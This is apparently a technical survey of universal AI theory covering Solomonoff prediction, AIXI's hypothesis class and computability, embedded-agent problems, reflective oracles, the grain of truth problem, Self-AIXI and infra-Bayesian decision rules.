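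The same arithmetic applies to two boxes that emit the same uncomputable digits. The predictor loses about one bit on each digit from the first box, but soon learns to expect the same digit from the second. The arithmetic also applies to a single halting box if the predictor later sees checks of the box's answers. It can learn to expect each check to agree with the box, and the loss from learning this rule doesn't grow with the length of the programs people ask about. The rule is most of what someone who believes the box solves the halting problem can use, since they can't work out the answers to the hard questions either.

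The calculation compares only two hypotheses, and the full mixture needs a separate proof. The regret bound covers the total loss on all symbols, so the mixture could in principle offset mistakes on the copied digits with small gains elsewhere. *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) considers sequences in which every second bit repeats the one before it and the other bits are arbitrary, possibly uncomputable. It proves that the predictor's probability for the correct repeated bit approaches 1, provided that its probabilities are rescaled to add up to one at each step. Without rescaling, this probability stays above a fixed positive number but may not approach 1, because some weight stays on programs that print nothing more.

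Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, note that this proof depends on an unpublished result and that they could find no public version of it. Their own proof also gives a rate of convergence. For any computable pattern, the squared errors on the bits it determines have a finite sum, so the errors shrink to zero. The bound on this sum grows exponentially with the length $k$ of the pattern's program, but only polynomially for classification rules that run within a fixed computable time limit, as copying does. For some patterns, the sum of the unsquared errors can grow without limit, though very slowly.

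The predictor can also learn to use the digits of $\Omega$. A program can read them from the percepts and calculate which programs halt, and so predict which conjectures mathematicians will eventually prove or refute. This calculation finishes if the digits are correct but may run forever if they are wrong. A second theorem by Lattimore and colleagues applies here because it covers rules that are guaranteed to produce an output only on the history that actually occurs. So in an endless sequence that alternates true digits of $\Omega$ with halting questions that those digits settle, the rescaled predictor becomes almost certain of the correct answers.

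The objection still holds in two respects. The predictor can't forecast the digits of $\Omega$ before they appear, and it represents an oracle only as a regularity in its percepts. Lattimore and colleagues also leave open whether their theorem holds for rules that sometimes run forever instead of declining to predict. Their example is a rule that correctly predicts "halts" for every program that halts and gives no output for the others.

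AIXI might still not buy the box or even test it. The copying programs gain weight only if the agent sees the checks, and an agent with a dogmatic prior may never look at them.

### Do people reason any better?

Defenders of Solomonoff prediction reply that its hypotheses are forecasters, which need not describe the world correctly. Sterkenburg quotes the statistician Mark Schervish's quip that statisticians are limited by computability but nature, as far as he knows, isn't. On this view, a person who reasons about the box is another forecaster and can't beat the mixture by more than a fixed number of bits. Even someone certain that a signal from space consists of the digits of $\Omega$ can't say what the next digit will be.

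This reply assumes that human reasoning is computable. Because brains are physical, much of the evidence for that is also evidence that physics is computable, so the assumption is weakest when physics is uncomputable, which is the case the objection is about. If a person had an uncomputable ability to guess whether programs halt, the regret bound wouldn't cover it. The predictor could still learn to copy the person's guesses if it heard them in time, but a person who kept them private could outperform it without limit.

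The shortest program that reasons like a good mathematician may also be far longer than a thousand bits. If so, the guarantee implies nothing about the sheet. The copying argument is more useful here because it needs only a short program.

The aliens' box would remove Neth's objection, in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022), that nobody can use an uncomputable prior. A program can approximate the universal mixture from below, so a halting oracle could determine whether the mixture's probability for a given string exceeds a given fraction. The box's owner could therefore calculate Solomonoff's predictions to any desired accuracy.

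The last counter-reply concerns beliefs about digits that nobody will ever check. Suppose all thousand digits are correct, but people will verify only 200 before they lose interest. A person who trusts the sheet has a true belief about the other 800. AIXI's mixture gives a probability to what a check of digit 201 would show, because it predicts the percepts that would follow any action, including ordering the check. It assigns no other probabilities about $\Omega$. For an agent that maximises a reward in its percepts, I see no loss here beyond the usual risk of wrong predictions about untried actions. An agent whose goal was to own a genuine halting oracle would be worse off, since no hypothesis in its class contains one, just as no hypothesis in AIXI-atomic's class contains a nucleus among its basic objects.

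### Stronger machines

Letting the hypotheses consult a halting oracle puts the box in the class. But Dai points out that machines with this oracle have a halting problem of their own, and a box that solved that problem would again have a prior probability of zero. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) likewise notes that the diagonal argument against a universal computable predictor still works relative to any deterministic oracle.

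Dai had earlier proposed measuring complexity by the length of an object's shortest description in a formal set theory, where a description of $l$ symbols from an alphabet of $n$ has weight $n^{-l}$. This measure covers halting oracles at every level, but gives zero weight to a device that decides the truth of every statement of set theory, because no formula of that theory can define such a device. Dai left open whether induction can't be formalised, whether nobody has yet found the right formalism, or whether our intuition is wrong.

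A comment on *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* puts the difficulty in general terms. Every distribution $P$ gives an absurdly small probability to some object with a short description, such as the first string, in some fixed order, whose probability under $P$ is below one in $10^{1000}$. According to the comment, a correct formalisation of Occam's razor should give such an object more weight because its description is short. Another commenter asks why it should, which seems to me the right question. A person who believes in the string can't use the description to predict its digits until someone supplies the string, and at that point the predictor can copy it too.

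### Continuous physics

Ordinary physical theories use real numbers, almost all of which are uncomputable. An uncomputable parameter is a much milder problem than an oracle. The universal prior gives its exact value zero weight, but Hutter notes that the computable values are typically dense in the class, meaning that some computable value lies as close as we like to any given value.

Suppose a clock ticks at a regular interval whose length is an uncomputable number of seconds. To predict a million ticks, each to within a thousandth of an interval, a program needs the length to about one part in a billion, or 30 binary digits. Doubling the number of ticks requires only one more digit. So although the hypothesis class doesn't contain the true clock, the number of digits needed to approximate it this accurately grows only logarithmically with time.

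Even a physical constant equal to $\Omega$ could do little harm to prediction if observers had to measure it statistically, like the coin whose chance of heads is uncomputable. Estimating such a chance to 20 binary digits takes about $4^{20}$ tosses, roughly a trillion, and the universal mixture loses only about 20 extra bits, plus a constant, over those tosses. The aliens' sheet reveals a new digit with every symbol, so the mixture loses about 20 bits on the first 20 symbols.

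Chaotic systems can reveal digits much faster. Suppose a system doubles any difference in its starting position at every step, and a sensor records which half of its range the system is in. The sensor then reads out the binary digits of the starting position, one per step. A program would need one more of these digits for every step it predicts. For a typical starting position, the digits are as unpredictable as coin flips, so the mixture does about as well as any predictor that doesn't know the position in advance.

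The issue wouldn't arise if physical quantities had only finitely many digits. Chaitin discusses mathematical and physical arguments for this view, drawing on the work of the mathematician Émile Borel. But a discrete world isn't necessarily computable, since a halting oracle's answers are a sequence of yes-or-no bits that no program can compute.

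## Worlds that contain the agent itself

A world that contains a machine running AIXI is outside AIXI's hypothesis class, even if it contains no halting oracle, because AIXI's choices are harder to compute than anything its hypotheses can generate. If physics is computable, no such machine can exist, and AIXI's class includes every world with ordinary computers in it. But the agents that people can run have the same problem on a smaller scale. They can evaluate only the hypotheses that fit within their computing resources, and a complete simulation of a world that includes the agent will usually require more.

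### How hard AIXI is to compute

We can rank uncomputable problems by the number of halting oracles they require. The first oracle answers halting questions about ordinary programs, the second answers them about programs that use the first, and so on. One oracle is enough for the limit-computable problems, where a program's guesses eventually settle on the answer. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, argue that an ideal agent has to be limit-computable if it is to guide practical research. For AIXI with an infinite life and discounted rewards, they prove the following bounds on the number of oracles:

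| | Best action | Action within a chosen margin of the best |
|---|---|---|
| Original value formula | more than one, at most three | more than one, at most two |
| Corrected value formula | at least one, at most two | exactly one |

The lower bounds hold for particular universal machines. The original formula is harder to compute because it counts only futures in which the interaction never ends. Ties also make it harder to compute which action to take. If two actions have exactly the same expected reward, either will do, but no finite calculation can show that they are equal rather than very slightly different. An agent can avoid this problem by accepting any action whose expected reward is within a margin of the best.

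The environments in AIXI's class are much easier to compute than AIXI itself. A program can approximate their percept probabilities from below, and if an environment is deterministic and never stops, a program can compute the next percept. The class therefore doesn't include a deterministic world whose percepts reveal what an AIXI inside it would do.

Suppose a world has two levers. Before each pull, the world computes which lever AIXI will choose and puts a reward of 1 behind the other one, so AIXI receives 0 at every step. If AIXI were certain that it lived in this world, it would choose the lever with the reward, which by construction is the lever it doesn't choose. So no agent that always picks a definite best action can be certain that it lives in such a world.

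The contradiction doesn't arise for AIXI, because its hypothesis class omits this world. AIXI receives only zero rewards, and the hypothesis that neither lever ever gives a reward predicts them perfectly. That hypothesis is wrong at every step about the lever AIXI didn't pull. An agent that flipped a coin would receive an average reward of 1/2, since the world could calculate the coin's odds but not its result.

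### A world behind a screen

AIXI's hypotheses give no probabilities for the agent's actions, and the world can influence AIXI only by sending it percepts. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons without supposing that the game is simulating him. AIXI might learn that there is a warm computer in the room, but it treats its actions as coming from outside the world that contains the computer.

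Some critics conclude that AIXI can't learn that it can die, and that it might drop an anvil on its own hardware to see what happens. An anonymous AIXI specialist disagreed, arguing that for an agent that maximises reward, the end of all percepts is no different from a permanently black screen with a fixed reward, and AIXI has hypotheses that predict a black screen. The specialist accepted that AIXI might drop the anvil before learning that this is harmful, but said the same is true of any learner, including a child. Its trainers can teach it by giving low rewards when it takes milder risks, the specialist added.

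The specialist gives a similar answer about damage to the chip that runs AIXI. Suppose that after step 718, the command to move the left arm moves the right arm instead. AIXI believes it gave the usual command and sees the wrong arm move. This is just another environment, which AIXI can learn if the change is computable.

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) supports the first part of this reply by proving that, if we read the missing probability in AIXI's mixture as a chance of dying, death is equivalent for a reward-maximising agent to a state with reward 0 forever. The agent's attitude to death therefore depends on the reward scale. If rewards run from −1 to 0 instead of from 0 to 1, death brings the highest possible reward, and an agent that knows its environment will seek death.

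So AIXI can represent the consequences of its death, but it may not expect them. The critics argue that a program whose output goes black after the anvil falls is longer than one whose output continues in some other way, and that AIXI has never experienced its own death. The claim about length is doubtful if the agent has seen its camera go dark whenever something covered it, or has watched other robots stop working after an accident, because a short program might cover those cases and the anvil together.

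### When physics already determines the output

Paul Christiano describes a different failure in *AIXI and Existential Despair*. An approximate AIXI runs on a computer inside an indestructible box, with one wire for its percepts and one for its actions. The laws and starting conditions of the universe have a short description, and locating the two wires takes another 10,000 bits. Christiano compares two hypotheses. In Model 1, physics governs everything except the output wire, where the agent's actions enter from outside. In Model 2, physics also governs the computer that produces the signals on the output wire, and the hypothesis does not use the actions it receives as input.

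Both models predict every percept correctly, so evidence never changes their relative weights. Model 2 is shorter because it doesn't have to specify where the actions enter the world. Christiano estimates that this saves roughly 10,000 bits, which gives Model 2 about $2^{10{,}000}$ times the weight of Model 1. But under Model 2 the agent's actions make no difference, so Model 2 doesn't affect which action it chooses.

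As with AIXI-atomic's diamonds, the choice then depends on strange hypotheses with less weight. Christiano's example is Model 3, in which the agent's actions have no effect unless they spell out a certain 19-bit string, which brings a large reward. If Model 3 is 100 bits longer than Model 2, it still has $2^{9{,}900}$ times the weight of Model 1. The agent tries the string, receives nothing unusual, and moves on to the next one. One commenter suggests that such hypotheses cancel out, because for each one that predicts a reward, another predicts a loss. They would cancel only if their weights were exactly equal, and a difference of one bit in length gives the shorter hypothesis twice the weight of the other.

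Christiano has to assume, unrealistically, that a physical computer can perform perfect Solomonoff induction. Model 2 isn't in the real AIXI's hypothesis class, because no program can reproduce AIXI's outputs. An approximation of AIXI can't run Model 2 in full either, because the simulation would contain the approximation itself. It can check nearly every signal on the output wire against Model 1 but only a few against Model 2, which might lead it to favour Model 1. Christiano doesn't expect this to save the agent, because a sensible reasoner should give some fixed probability to a theory it can't fully simulate, as people do with physics. An agent that can watch its own hardware at work also has good evidence for Model 2.

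Another commenter objects that AIXI's hypotheses receive the actions as input and don't have to explain them. That is true, but Model 1 needs its extra bits to locate the wire, and receiving the actions as input helps it only when physics can't predict what the agent will do. Suppose a Geiger counter chooses some of the actions at random between two options, and the agent can see their effects. Model 2 then loses one bit relative to Model 1 for each such action, because it has to guess the effect. After about 10,000 random actions, the two models would be equally probable. An agent that occasionally acts at random may therefore come to believe that its actions affect the world, provided that its approximate inference can make this comparison.

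### Joint AIXI

Since the trouble comes from treating actions differently from percepts, the obvious remedy is to treat them the same. Wyeth and Hutter call the resulting agent joint AIXI. It applies the universal prior to the whole history, so each hypothesis $\nu$ predicts the agent's actions as well as its percepts. If $h$ is the history so far, the agent predicts the percept after action $a$ with

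$$\xi_U(e \mid h a) = \sum_{\nu} w(\nu \mid h a)\, \nu(e \mid h a), \qquad w(\nu \mid h a) = w(\nu)\, \frac{\nu(h a)}{\xi_U(h a)}$$

It then plans as AIXI does, except that the weights now depend on how well each hypothesis predicted the agent's actions, including the action being considered.

Suppose an agent gives equal weight to two hypotheses. Under the first, it pulls the right lever 90% of the time and the lever gives a reward of 1. Under the second, it pulls the right lever 10% of the time and the lever gives a reward of 0. AIXI expects a reward of 0.5 from the right lever. Joint AIXI counts the pull as evidence for the first hypothesis, so it expects 0.9. Wyeth and Hutter identify this as a form of evidential decision theory, which ranks actions by how good it would be to learn that one had taken them.

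Researchers had usually assumed that joint AIXI fails, without proving it. Wyeth and Hutter prove that it does in one of the simplest possible worlds, where the agent chooses 0 or 1 and receives its choice back as the reward. AIXI's mixture contains a short program for this echo, so its total log loss is bounded for every sequence of actions. The proof that joint AIXI fails applies Lattimore and colleagues' negative result about copied bits, treating the first bit of each pair as the action and the second as the reward. For some infinite sequence of actions, joint AIXI's probability for the correct reward falls short of 1 by a fixed amount infinitely often, so its total loss grows without limit.

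The proof assumes that an adversary picks the actions, using the predictor's own forecasts at each step. Joint AIXI may never act that way. In the echo world it ought to choose 1 every time. If it does so from some point on, its whole history is computable, and its predictions converge by Solomonoff's theorem. Wyeth and Hutter consider the worst case because AIXI's actions don't come from any process in its hypothesis class, which makes it hard to guarantee anything about them. They say they don't know whether joint AIXI learns to behave well in reasonable environments.

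Rescaling the mixture's probabilities removes the failure, as it does for copied bits. Joint AIXI's probability for the correct percept then goes to 1 in every deterministic environment that never stops producing percepts, even if an adversary chooses the actions. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this result extends to stochastic environments, but the question is open.

They also mention a mixture that might be better than either. It uses the same joint hypotheses but updates their weights only on how well they predicted the percepts. Up to a constant factor, this mixture gives every sequence of percepts at least as much probability as AIXI's mixture does, so it has no difficulty with the echo.

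### The grain of truth problem

A world with two AIXIs is outside the hypothesis class of both. Game theorists ran into the same problem in the 1990s. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that Bayesian players in an endlessly repeated game converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain more than a small amount by changing policy. The theorem requires each player's prior to contain a grain of truth about the others, who are also Bayesian players. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of policies that also contains the best policies for players whose priors are over that class.

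In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) give a small class of policies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that contains a Bayesian player's best policy. In each round, both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each gains by defecting whatever the other does. One policy in the class cooperates until the other player defects, then defects forever. Each of the others does the same, but also starts defecting after a fixed round. A Bayesian player who believes that the opponent follows one of these policies will cooperate until a defection seems close enough, then defect first, which is also a policy in the class. But if we add tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, the best policy is no longer in the class. Leike and colleagues call this typical, because a Bayesian agent usually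 has to be more powerful than the environments it considers.

AIXI has the same problem. Giving its hypotheses a halting oracle doesn't help, because its best policy then becomes harder to compute as well.

### How a reflective oracle works

The solution uses a reflective oracle, which may answer some questions at random. The questions are about programs that can flip coins and consult the same oracle. Each one asks whether a program $T$ outputs 1 on an input $x$ with probability greater than a fraction $p$. The oracle has to answer yes if the probability is greater than $p$ and no if it is smaller. If the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may answer at random with any odds. The rules also do not fully determine its answer if $T$ might run forever.

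A program can ask the oracle whether the program itself outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability $q$, the program outputs 1 with probability $1-q$. If $q$ were greater than 1/2, the program would output 1 less than half the time, so the oracle would always have to answer no, and $q$ would be 0. If $q$ were less than 1/2, the oracle would always have to answer yes, and $q$ would be 1. Both cases are contradictory, so $q$ must be 1/2, and the rules allow the oracle to answer at random in that case.

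An agent can also use the oracle to choose actions. Let $V(\text{left})$ and $V(\text{right})$ be the expected rewards of its two options, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A program can output 1 with probability

$$\tfrac12\big(V(\text{left}) - V(\text{right}) + 1\big)$$

which is greater than 1/2 exactly when left is better. The agent asks the oracle whether it is greater than 1/2 and goes left if the answer is yes. If the options are equally good, the answer may be random, but then either action is optimal. The agent never has to detect a tie, which was one of the things that made AIXI so hard to compute.

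Suppose the world from earlier, which puts the reward behind the lever the agent doesn't choose, uses the oracle to determine whether the agent will probably pull left, and the agent uses it to determine which lever is worth more. If the agent were more likely to pull left, the world would put the reward on the right, so the agent would pull right instead. The same contradiction arises if the agent is more likely to pull right. The only consistent solution is for both to choose left or right with equal probability. The agent then earns 1/2 on average, as much as the coin-flipper.

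### What the enlarged class contains, and its price

The new hypothesis class contains every environment that a coin-flipping program can generate with the oracle's help, including all computable environments. When a program might stop producing output, the oracle assigns the missing probability to the possible percepts, so every hypothesis gives probabilities that add up to one. Leike and colleagues prove that a program with the oracle can compute an optimal policy for the mixture over the class, for any prior that a program can approximate from below. The class therefore includes worlds that contain other Bayesian agents using the same class, and each agent gives the others' actual behavior a positive prior probability, a property called a grain of truth.

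If the players know which game they are playing and that the others are Bayesian, Kalai and Lehrer's theorem should then apply. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) write in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that the 2016 paper did not formulate or prove this part fully correctly. Their group includes Leike and Jessica Taylor, two of the three people who wrote the 2016 paper. The 2025 paper supplies the missing proof and extends the oracle from binary outputs to larger sets of actions and percepts.

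If the players don't know the game, a grain of truth isn't enough. Leike and colleagues show this with matching pennies, where each of two players shows heads or tails, and the first wins 1 if the coins match while the second wins 1 if they differ. Both players have the true world in their hypothesis class, but their dogmatic priors make each expect a catastrophe if it deviates from a fixed pattern. The first repeats heads, heads, tails forever and the second always shows heads, so the first wins two thirds of the rounds and the second wins one third. Either could win every round by responding to the other's pattern, but neither does because of the catastrophe it expects.

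Thompson sampling solves this, as it did for a single agent. If all the players use it over the new class, the probability that each player is within a chosen margin of its best response goes to 1 in any computable game, whether or not they know the game. The players still don't learn what would happen after moves that nobody makes, so they may respond badly if someone makes one.

This approach requires an oracle that no program can compute, but Leike and colleagues prove that some reflective oracle is limit-computable. Their algorithm lists all possible questions. At stage $k$, it assigns rounded answer probabilities to the first $k$ questions, runs the programs in them for $k$ steps, and looks for answers that break the rules. If it can't extend its current answers to the next stage, it backtracks. The answers eventually settle, though nobody can tell when. For the same reason, the oracle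 can't serve as a halting oracle.

All the agents also have to share one oracle, which is a less obvious drawback. There may be many consistent ways to answer the questions, and they can lead to different behaviour. For example, if two drivers only need to choose the same side of the road, they might both keep left under one oracle and both keep right under another. The choice of oracle determines the side before the drivers have learned anything about each other, and agents that consulted different oracles would lose the guarantee.

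Reflective oracles also fix the failure that Wyeth and Hutter found in the echo world. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* shows that a universal predictor over the new class learns any computable pattern in selected bits, even if the pattern involves chance and the other bits are arbitrary. The proof constructs a hypothesis that follows the pattern where it applies and copies the predictor's forecasts everywhere else. This hypothesis is in the new class, so the predictor can't do much worse than the hypothesis does. With the ordinary universal prior, the hypothesis would generally be outside the class, because no program can approximate the predictor's forecasts from below. The bound on the total squared error grows in proportion to the length of the pattern's description, whereas Bauwens and Kuznetsov's general bound for the ordinary predictor grows exponentially with that length.

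The same method shows that the predictor is calibrated on every sequence, whether or not the true process is in the class. Suppose it kept giving a 70% chance to events that happen 60% of the time. A rival predictor that changed those forecasts to 60% would gain about 0.023 nats on each. If the rival takes 100 bits to specify, the regret bound allows only about 3,000 such forecasts.

### Self-AIXI

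Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, predicts its own actions for a different reason, to avoid AIXI's search through all possible futures. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) describes Self-AIXI as keeping a second mixture, over policies, and updating it on what the agent actually does. At each step, the agent estimates how much reward would follow each action if it then behaved as this mixture predicts, and takes the action with the highest estimate.

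This works only if the class of policies contains an optimal one. Catt and colleagues assume that it does, without specifying the class. Wyeth and colleagues use reflective oracles to define a suitable class. The policies that a program can compute with such an oracle include optimal policies for the mixture, so the agent can have consistent beliefs about its own behaviour.

A second gap is that the agent may never correct a false belief about its own actions. Suppose it can stay where it is and receive 0.1, or go through a door and then press a button for a reward of 1. It believes it would press the button only 5% of the time, so it expects just 0.05 from going through. It therefore stays, and never learns that it would in fact press the button, because pressing would clearly be its best action once it was through the door.

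Kim and Lee write that the original proof of Self-AIXI's long-run optimality relies on unjustified assumptions, and they credit Wyeth with noticing this. To fix the problem, they make the agent take a random action with a small probability $\varepsilon$ at each step. In the example, the agent would then sometimes go through the door, press the button, and learn that it does so. They prove that this version becomes nearly optimal in the long run, with a shortfall that depends on $\varepsilon$.

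### Hypotheses about whole universes

Self-AIXI assumes that its own policy and its environment are independent, so it can't use what it learns about its own behavior to predict other agents, even if they run the same program. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by Alexander Meulemans, Rajai Nasser and colleagues at Google and elsewhere, removes this assumption. Each hypothesis describes a whole universe, including the agent. The agent predicts its percepts and actions jointly, as joint AIXI does, but reflective oracles put the true universe in its hypothesis class, so there is no need to treat its actions as an adversary's.

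Meulemans and colleagues first work out how agents behave if their hypothesis class contains a grain of truth, then construct such a class that also includes every computable universe. They show that a simplicity prior makes an agent expect others to resemble it. Suppose the agent's policy takes 1,000 bits to describe. Adding an exact copy of the agent to a universe might take only 20 more bits, while adding a particular unrelated agent with an equally long description takes another 1,000. Unrelated agents are so numerous that together they may outweigh the copy at first, but the copy gains weight relative to them whenever the other agent does what the first would have done.

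This changes what the agent does in a prisoner's dilemma against its copy. Suppose each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. An ordinary game-theoretic agent treats the copy's move as fixed, so it defects and gains 1 or 2 points, depending on that move. The embedded agent expects the copy to make the same move it does, so it compares 3 points for cooperating with 1 for defecting, and cooperates.

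Meulemans and colleagues prove that such agents converge to "subjective embedded equilibria", in which each agent's policy is close to the best response given its beliefs about the universe, including how similar the other agents are to it. Those beliefs may still be wrong about actions the agent never takes. Meulemans and colleagues define a separate "embedded equilibrium" for agents that respond to the actual similarities.

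Reflective oracles don't solve the problem of limited computing power. Wyeth and Hutter call this the main limitation of a reflective AIXI, and say it is unclear how such an agent would treat improvements to itself. An agent with unlimited computation has no use for a faster processor, so the theory doesn't show how a real agent should value the hardware it runs on. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring went furthest in putting the agent inside the world. In their most extreme model, from 2012, the agent is a stretch of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the universe, and the rest of the universe can overwrite them. Wyeth and Hutter accept that this model seems to capture every problem of being part of the world, but they doubt that a model with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence.

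## Agents designed without the assumption that some hypothesis is true

Reflective oracles enlarge the hypothesis class until it contains the truth. Another approach keeps the class small but allows hypotheses that predict some things and leave the rest open. Such a hypothesis can be true of a world far more complicated than itself. For example, an agent that can't compute what its neighbour will do next may still notice that he never works on Sundays.

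### Hypotheses with gaps

A credal set is a set of probability distributions that an agent uses together as one belief, with no weights among them. Suppose an agent knows only that an urn holds 100 balls and that at most 25 of them are red. Its credal set contains every distribution that gives red a probability between 0 and 1/4. Theorists usually require the set to be convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members.

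Without weights, the agent can't average over the set to get an expected reward. The usual substitute is the expectation under the worst member:

$$\mathbf{E}_\Psi[f] = \min_{\mu \in \Psi} \mathbf{E}_\mu[f]$$

Here $\Psi$ is the credal set and $f$ is the reward. The agent takes the action that maximizes this minimum, a rule known as maximin.

In one example, an agent faces an endless sequence of bits. Every even-numbered bit is 0, and the odd-numbered bits can be anything and may even depend on what the agent does. The credal set contains every distribution under which the even-numbered bits are all 0 with probability 1. Before each bit, the agent can guess its value or decline. The reward is 1 for a correct guess, 0 for a wrong one and 0.45 for declining. The agent guesses 0 on even-numbered bits, because this gives a reward of 1 under every distribution in the set. It declines on odd-numbered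 bits, because either guess gives 0 in the worst case. It is therefore guaranteed a total reward of 1.45 for every pair of bits.

A Bayesian agent that models the odd bits as independent fair coin flips expects to earn 0.5 from each guess, so it guesses. If another agent predicts those guesses and sets the odd bits to the opposite, the Bayesian agent earns 0 on every odd bit. A richer hypothesis class would help, since a short program can represent the rule that guesses on odd bits are always wrong. But the Bayesian agent still needs a suitable hypothesis for whatever the odd bits do, whereas the partial hypothesis is true whatever they do.

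The rescaled universal mixture would also learn to predict the even bits, by the theorem of Lattimore and colleagues on selected bits. Credal sets change how the agent handles the bits it can't predict.

### Choosing by least regret

The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy first proposed partial hypotheses of this kind for the grain of truth problem. Two equally powerful agents can't simulate each other, but each can learn some facts about the other's behaviour. In her proposal, an incomplete model is a program that can toss coins and also request bits that follow no probability distribution. The program's output is a credal set, which contains one distribution for each way of supplying those bits, as well as the averages of these distributions. Shorter programs get more weight, as in the universal prior.

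Kosoy chose minimax regret as the decision rule instead of maximin. For each distribution in the set, the agent's regret is the difference between the best expected reward available under that distribution and the expected reward of its own choice. The agent minimises its largest regret over the set.

Suppose the left lever gives a reward of 0.4 and the right lever gives an average reward somewhere between 0.3 and 1. An agent that uses maximin pulls the left lever, because 0.4 is more than the right lever's worst case of 0.3. An agent that uses minimax regret pulls the right lever, because it then misses out on at most 0.1, compared with as much as 0.6 if it pulls the left. If this agent can randomise, it pulls the right lever with probability 6/7, which reduces its largest expected regret to about 0.09.

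She preferred regret to maximin because maximin gives no reason to explore in a bandit problem where the agent knows nothing about the arms. In the worst case no arm ever gives a reward, so every policy is equally bad.

However, if the agent applies the regret rule again after an observation, it may choose an action that contradicts its original plan. Kosoy addressed this by having the agent commit to a whole policy in advance.

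### Updating without contradicting earlier plans

Kosoy and Alex Appel later developed infra-Bayesianism, a framework that again uses maximin and adds a way to update. AXRP (2021), a podcast, introduces it as a response to two problems. The agent may be unable to consider the exact form of its environment, and the environment may simulate the agent's future choices and treat the agent better or worse now because of them.

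Maximin by itself also produces contradictory plans. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, by Diffractor (Appel's pen name), illustrates this with a coin toss. The agent sees a fair coin land, says "heads" or "tails", and receives a reward. In the environment COPY, it gets 1 for naming the side it saw and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, it gets 0.5 after tails whatever it says, but after heads it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The agent assigns no probabilities to the two environments.

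If the coin lands tails, saying "tails" is best in COPY and makes no difference in REVERSE HEADS. That leaves two sensible plans:

| Plan | Expected reward in COPY | Expected reward in REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the side that lands | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

Before the toss, the agent therefore plans to always say "tails". Suppose the coin lands heads. Both environments gave this a probability of 1/2, so conditioning doesn't favour either. Each answer is worth 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, so both have a worst case of 0, and the agent no longer has a reason to follow its plan. If REVERSE HEADS instead gave a reward of 0.1 for saying "heads" after heads, then "heads" would have a worst case of 0.1 and the agent would break its plan by saying it. Yet before the toss, always saying "tails" would still have been the better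 plan, with a worst case of 0.5 rather than 0.3.

The updated agent has ignored the reward it would have received if the coin had landed tails. In expectation this was 0.5 in COPY but only 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. Infra-Bayesianism keeps these amounts. A belief is a set of pairs $(m, b)$. The first part, $m$, is a distribution cut down to the histories that agree with the observations, without rescaling to make it add up to one. The second part, $b$, is the expected reward from the histories that the observations have ruled out. The agent chooses the action that maximises

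$$\min_{(m,\,b)} \big( m(U) + b \big)$$

where $m(U)$ is the reward still to come, weighted by $m$. After heads, saying "heads" gives $0.5 + 0.5 = 1$ for COPY and $0 + 0.25 = 0.25$ for REVERSE HEADS. Saying "tails" gives $0 + 0.5 = 0.5$ and $0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75$. The worst cases are 0.25 and 0.5, the same as before the toss, so the agent says "tails".

The pairs also record how well each distribution predicted the evidence. Suppose distribution A gave an observation a probability of 50% and B gave it 1%, and that the agent expected 0.6 under either if it saw something else. It now chooses between two actions:

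| | Reward under A | Reward under B | Worst case after ordinary conditioning | Worst case with $(m, b)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.55 |
| Action 2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.40 |

Ordinary conditioning treats A and B as equally important and picks action 2. With the pairs, B's total is about 0.6 for either action, because B gave the observation so little probability. A's total is 0.55 for action 1 and 0.40 for action 2, so the agent picks action 1.

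To calculate $b$, the agent must know its reward function and what it would have done in situations that never arose. A Bayesian agent can update its beliefs without knowing either. To avoid contradictory plans, infra-Bayesianism therefore gives up the separation between what an agent believes and what it wants.

Diffractor describes the Nirvana trick for the second problem, worlds that predict the agent. The credal set contains one environment for each possible prediction, and the agent receives an infinite reward if it acts differently from the prediction in its environment, so the worst case is always an environment where the prediction is correct. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts $1,000,000 in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave an open box containing $1,000. With the trick, the worst case is $1,000,000 for taking only the closed box and $1,000 for taking both, so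 the agent takes only the closed box. Without the trick, the worst cases are $0 and $1,000, so the agent takes both. The version with infinite reward works only for deterministic policies.

### What counts as success

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, define success relative to each partial hypothesis. In each of $T$ rounds, the agent picks an action, receives an observation and calculates its reward from the two. A model $M$ gives each action $a$ a convex set $M(a)$ of distributions over observations. An environment is consistent with $M$ if the true distribution is in $M(a)$ after every history and for every action. It can change from round to round and respond to anything the agent has done. The model promises a reward per round of

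$$v_M = \max_a \min_{\mu \in M(a)} \mathbf{E}_\mu[r]$$

and the agent's regret relative to $M$ is $T v_M$ minus the total reward it can expect, in the worst environment consistent with $M$.

The definition applies to the agent that pulled arm A forever for 0.4 per pull while arm B would have paid 0.8. Both of its hypotheses were false. We can replace them with two models that give only a range for each arm's average payoff. In the first, A pays between 0.3 and 0.5 and B between 0 and 1, so the agent can guarantee an average of 0.3 by pulling A. In the second, A pays at most 0.5 and B between 0.7 and 0.9, so it can guarantee 0.7 by pulling B. The true averages are consistent with both models. An agent with low regret relative to both has to earn about 0.7 per pull or more, so it can't stay with A.

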